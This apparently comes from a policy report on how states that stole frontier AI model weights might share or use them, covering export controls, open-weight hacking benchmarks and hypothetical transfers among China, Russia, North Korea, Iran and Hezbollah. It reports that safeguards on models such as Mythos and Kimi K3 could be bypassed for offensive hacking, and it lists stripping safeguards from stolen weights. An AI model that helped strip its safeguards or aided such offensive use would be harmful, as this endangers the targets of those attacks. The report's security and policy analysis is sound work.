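The supplier can instead run the model itself and send only finished results, such as a list of flaws in an enemy's software or an improved design for a guidance system. The partner has no access to the model and nothing it could use to build a general copy. It depends on the supplier for every new question and has to reveal what it wants to know. The supplier can check each result before sending it, which would be impractical with thousands of hosted requests a day. But the supplier cannot take a result back, and the partner can resell a missile design as easily as the weights. This option suits a partner with a few large problems better than one that needs quick answers all day.

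A supplier might one day be able to hand over a model in a sealed device and keep control of it, as with the welded reactors in the AUKUS submarines. *AI Security Priorities* discusses purpose-built hardware that would protect weights even from very capable attackers. The hardware is mainly meant to prevent theft, but a supplier could also use it to let a partner run a model without being able to copy it. However, the partner would hold the device and could spend years trying to open it, and a single success would give it a copy of the weights that the supplier could not take back. Even without opening the device, the partner could distil the model by recording its answers, and the supplier would not know unless the device reported back.

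The partner also has a say, and it will generally prefer its own copy, because every arrangement that gives the supplier more control makes the partner less secure. It can refuse a restrictive offer and use the best open-weight model instead, so the supplier can impose strict terms only while its own model is clearly better.

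## Which partners would receive a stolen model, and in what form

A state that stole a frontier model would have to decide who else could use it. The United States and China already decide this for models their own companies built.

### American controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American rule requiring a licence to export model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but not open-weight models, and it largely exempted companies based in the United States and 18 close partners. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026),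 says the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

Thirteen months later the Commerce Department imposed a much broader control on a single company. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and make them find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

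On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then added filters that block more hacking tasks and said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

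The order treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department this power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup. To guard against the same danger at home, the American government told its agencies in a national security memorandum that month to make sure that no vendor can unilaterally disable their AI systems, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A partner offered hosted access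 to a stolen model would have the same reason to ask for its own copy.

### Chinese controls

Most Chinese developers publish their weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. But the Chinese government has become more cautious about the country's best models. In July officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to those models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

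On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Their effect depends on how the technology leaves the country:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Exporting core models trained on sensitive state data, or AI that writes and alters malicious code | Prohibited |
| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | Needs a licence, which is automatic in lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud |
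| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Letting foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Exporting technology that is already public | Not covered |

These details come from two state media reports: the commerce ministry's explanation in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

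The draft also favours some partners. The ministry promised easier exports among members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. China offers open-weight models to developing countries as a "digital public good". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* cites a Chinese academic who is unusually explicit about the conditions attached.

China would therefore allow the kind of remote use that the United States briefly banned. It is more worried about a restricted model running on computers it does not control. This suggests that Chinese officials would also rather host a stolen model for partners than give them a copy, but the evidence is indirect because export rules for companies do not bind the state's own intelligence services.

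### A shared interest in keeping weights from terrorists

Great powers that steal AI models from one another may still agree that no terrorist group should have the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threats can restrain states but are unreliable against terrorists, so governments have to keep dangerous capabilities from them. A group that used a model to engineer a contagious disease could kill people in the country that supplied the model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore think that releasing such weights publicly may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them.

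They point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms to protect itself. There are signs of a similar interest in AI. China's commerce ministry said its ban on exporting malicious-code technology was partly meant to keep it from non-state actors. In September 2026, China and the United States also set up a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

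This argument is strongest for groups that no state sponsors and weaker for proxies, because a sponsor does not regard its own proxy as a terrorist group. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep AI chips from "small pariah states", but Russia buys weapons from North Korea and has used its UN veto to protect North Korea.

Governments have not treated even the terrorist danger as urgent. On 23 July 2026, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking (CAISI, the American team, 2026). Moonshot published the model's weights four days later. But governments might act differently if a model could clearly help someone make a biological weapon, because a pandemic is more frightening than hacking.

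### Secret use at home

A thief may gain most by telling nobody. In a blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee lists what an attacker could do with a stolen model:

- **Sell access to the public.** Banerjee doubts this would pay, because a country such as Russia has too few chips to compete with the developer on price.
- **Learn how the developer built it.** The weights reveal the design but little about the training methods.
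- **Remove the safeguards** and use the model for surveillance or weapons development.
- **Sell the weights to other states,** which Banerjee guesses might pay $100 million or more.
- **Use a model that the developer has not released** to speed up the thief's own AI research.
- **Publish the weights** for ideological reasons.

The main reason to keep a stolen, unreleased model secret is its value for research. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times as fast. If the thief kept that advantage for six months, it could do 30 months of work. No plausible sale would be worth as much to a country trying to catch up with the leaders. Sharing the model would also make the developer more likely to discover the theft.

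Banerjee's $100 million figure is a guess, and he gives reasons to think it is too high. Even if it is right, it is only a fifteenth of what the FBI says North Korea stole from Bybit in one attack.

The argument for secrecy applies best to China, which has large AI developers and the chips to run many experiments. Iran and North Korea could not use the model to build a better one. They would want it for hacking or weapons design, and a partner's help with those could be worth the extra risk. Sharing only finished results would also not necessarily reveal the theft.

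### What open-weight models already provide

A partner that can download a good model may gain little from a stolen one. According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI based the 2026 finding on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, before Kimi K3's weights were available.

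The joint British and American assessment of K3 gives a less favourable picture of open-weight models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover of a target program, in 41 attempts | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks on that network completed, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

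The American models ran without some of their usual safeguards, as a stolen copy probably would. The network had no active defenders, so all the models would probably do worse against a real target.

A patient attacker can partly make up for K3's lower success rate by trying more often. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by one of the best American models. This would work only if the failures did not alert the victim. Repetition is much less promising for taking over a program, which K3 never did. Its true success rate there could be anywhere from zero to about 7 per cent.

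Commey's model can put a rough number on what a transfer adds. It was designed to compare ways of releasing a model, but the same reasoning applies to giving one to a partner:

added capability after *t* years = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the partner, and 1/λ is the average time, in years, that the partner would otherwise wait for an adequate substitute. If the average wait is six months, the partner would have a 37 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after six months and a 14 per cent chance after a year. If the average wait is two years, those chances rise to 78 and 61 per cent.

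The wait for a substitute depends on the task, so a model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole attack. Commey also considers a hostile state that already has a substitute. Withholding another model takes nothing from that state but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. By the same reasoning, a stolen model adds almost nothing for a partner that already has a substitute.

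An open-weight model can be more useful than a more capable hosted one. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked analysis of the attacker's code as dangerous. The company finished the work with its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Open-weight models therefore meet many of a partner's needs, but they are not good enough for the hardest hacking and lack some abilities that the newest closed models have.

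### Four hypothetical holders

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model, so the inferences below draw on how states have shared other technologies. They assume that each state has secretly obtained the weights of a leading American model and that open-weight models remain some months behind. The table shows the transfer each state would most likely make to a foreign recipient if it shared the model at all.

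| Holder | Recipient | Form | Price | Main restraint | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Russia | Finished results or hosted access | Battlefield data and submarine technology | Loss of its lead and exposure of the theft | Soviet nuclear help to China |
| Russia | North Korea | Weights and a few servers | Shells, missiles and troops | North Korea could resell the weights | Their arms trade since 2023 |
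| North Korea | Iran | Weights | Money or oil | Its own hackers could earn more with the model | Its missile exports |
| Iran | Hezbollah | A smaller model with Iranian advisers | Attacks on Israel, not money | Israel could capture a copy | Guidance kits for Hezbollah's rockets |

China would probably keep the weights to itself and use them in its own AI research. Russia is the most likely partner because it badly needs help with AI and has recent experience of war to offer in return. But Russia and China distrust each other, and the Soviet Union withheld its newest weapons from China even when relations were good. China could give Russia a list of flaws in Ukrainian software without revealing that it had an American model. Letting Russia use the model on servers China controls would be more useful to Russia but harder to keep secret.

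Pakistan is the main alternative to Russia as a recipient. China gave Pakistan a warhead design, and that transfer is closer to handing over model weights than anything China is known to have done for Russia. If China mainly wanted to weaken India, it might give Pakistan a full copy of the model.

A Chinese company could also train its own model on the stolen model's answers and publish the result, which would help every partner at once. Publishing it would also help China's rivals, and American developers might recognise their model's answers in its output.

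Finding a full copy in Russia would overturn this inference. Confirmation that China had given Russia an unpublished Chinese model would seriously weaken it, because such a transfer would show much greater trust.

**Russia** has fewer chips than China, and hosting a model for others would be expensive. It apparently owes North Korea for a large part of the arms it has received, and a copy of the weights would be a very cheap way to pay. Sharing the model would do little to erode Russia's lead, because North Korea is not a serious rival in AI. Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so it would have less to fear from exposure than China. But North Korea has often resold weapons technology, and its hackers could use the model against Russian companies.

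China would be a richer buyer than North Korea and could offer chips in exchange, but it is also better placed to steal the model itself. Russia would also lose more by strengthening a powerful neighbour. If Russia sold the weights to China first, that would show that it needs chips more than it distrusts China. Proof that Russia had already paid North Korea in full with cash and oil would remove the main reason to expect a transfer to North Korea.

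North Korea sold missiles to almost anyone who could pay, and Iran was one of its best customers. Iran is probably less able than Russia or China to steal a frontier model, so it has more reason to buy one. North Korea would probably sell the weights themselves, because it has few advanced chips and would struggle to host the model. The price could be well below Banerjee's $100 million, since Iran could wait for an open-weight model or hope to buy a copy from someone else. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy stolen weights, which would exclude Iran.

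A better hacking model might help North Korea steal far more money than Iran would pay for it. North Korea would then do better to use the model first and sell it later, when newer models had made it less valuable. This reasoning would be wrong if North Korea turned down good offers for an old model, which would suggest that it treats weights more like its nuclear warheads than its Scuds. It would also be wrong if North Korea gave the weights to Russia to strengthen their alliance.

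**Iran** has usually given its proxies what they need for a particular kind of attack. Hezbollah now depends heavily on Iranian money and has worked with Iranian officers, so Iran could supervise it more closely than it could the Houthis. A smaller model trained for hacking could run on cheap hardware and would keep working if Israel cut Hezbollah's communications. But Israel has repeatedly penetrated Hezbollah, including when it detonated thousands of the group's pagers in September 2024. If Israel captured a full copy of the stolen model, the American developer could compare the weights with its own and confirm the theft.

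Iran might avoid that risk by carrying out the hacking itself and letting Hezbollah claim responsibility. The attack on Ziv Hospital shows that the two can cooperate without clear evidence of a transfer. If Iran gave the Houthis a full copy, that would overturn the inference, because it would mean that Iran valued its partners' independence more than secrecy or control.

The inference that China would keep the weights is the strongest of the four, because secret use, fear of exposure and China's caution towards Russia all support it. The inference about North Korea is the weakest, because it depends on an unknown price and on whether Iran would rather wait.

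### An unauthorised sale by an official

The most dangerous recipient might be one that no government chose, such as a buyer who deals privately with a corrupt official. A.Q. Khan needed factories, middlemen and aircraft to sell centrifuges, but an official with access to a stolen model's weights could carry them out on one portable drive. The buyer could be a state, a criminal gang or anyone else with a server and a way to pay secretly.

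Even a small risk from each person adds up. If 50 people could copy the file, and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of selling it in a given year, the chance of at least one sale that year would be about 22 per cent. With five people, it would be about 2.5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a thief might prefer to keep the model in one closed facility, even if its own research suffered somewhat.

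Secrecy can make such a sale easier, as it did in Pakistan. If a state hides a theft from its own auditors, they are less likely to notice an extra copy. Contractors such as i-Soon are a particular risk because one that stole the weights might have a copy before the state had decided how to protect them. China and Russia may therefore be more exposed to this risk than North Korea, which controls its hackers more closely.

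An unauthorised seller would also have trouble finding a buyer. Iraq suspected that the offer from Khan's intermediary was a trap, and buyers of a stolen model would have the same fear. Letting them test the model could reassure them, but each test would increase the seller's risk of discovery.

Hardware that lets staff use a model but not copy it would make this kind of sale much less likely. Evidence that the holder's leaders had approved the deal or shared the payment would show that the sale was in fact authorised. Investigators might never get that evidence, since a government caught sharing a stolen model would have a strong reason to blame one of its officials.
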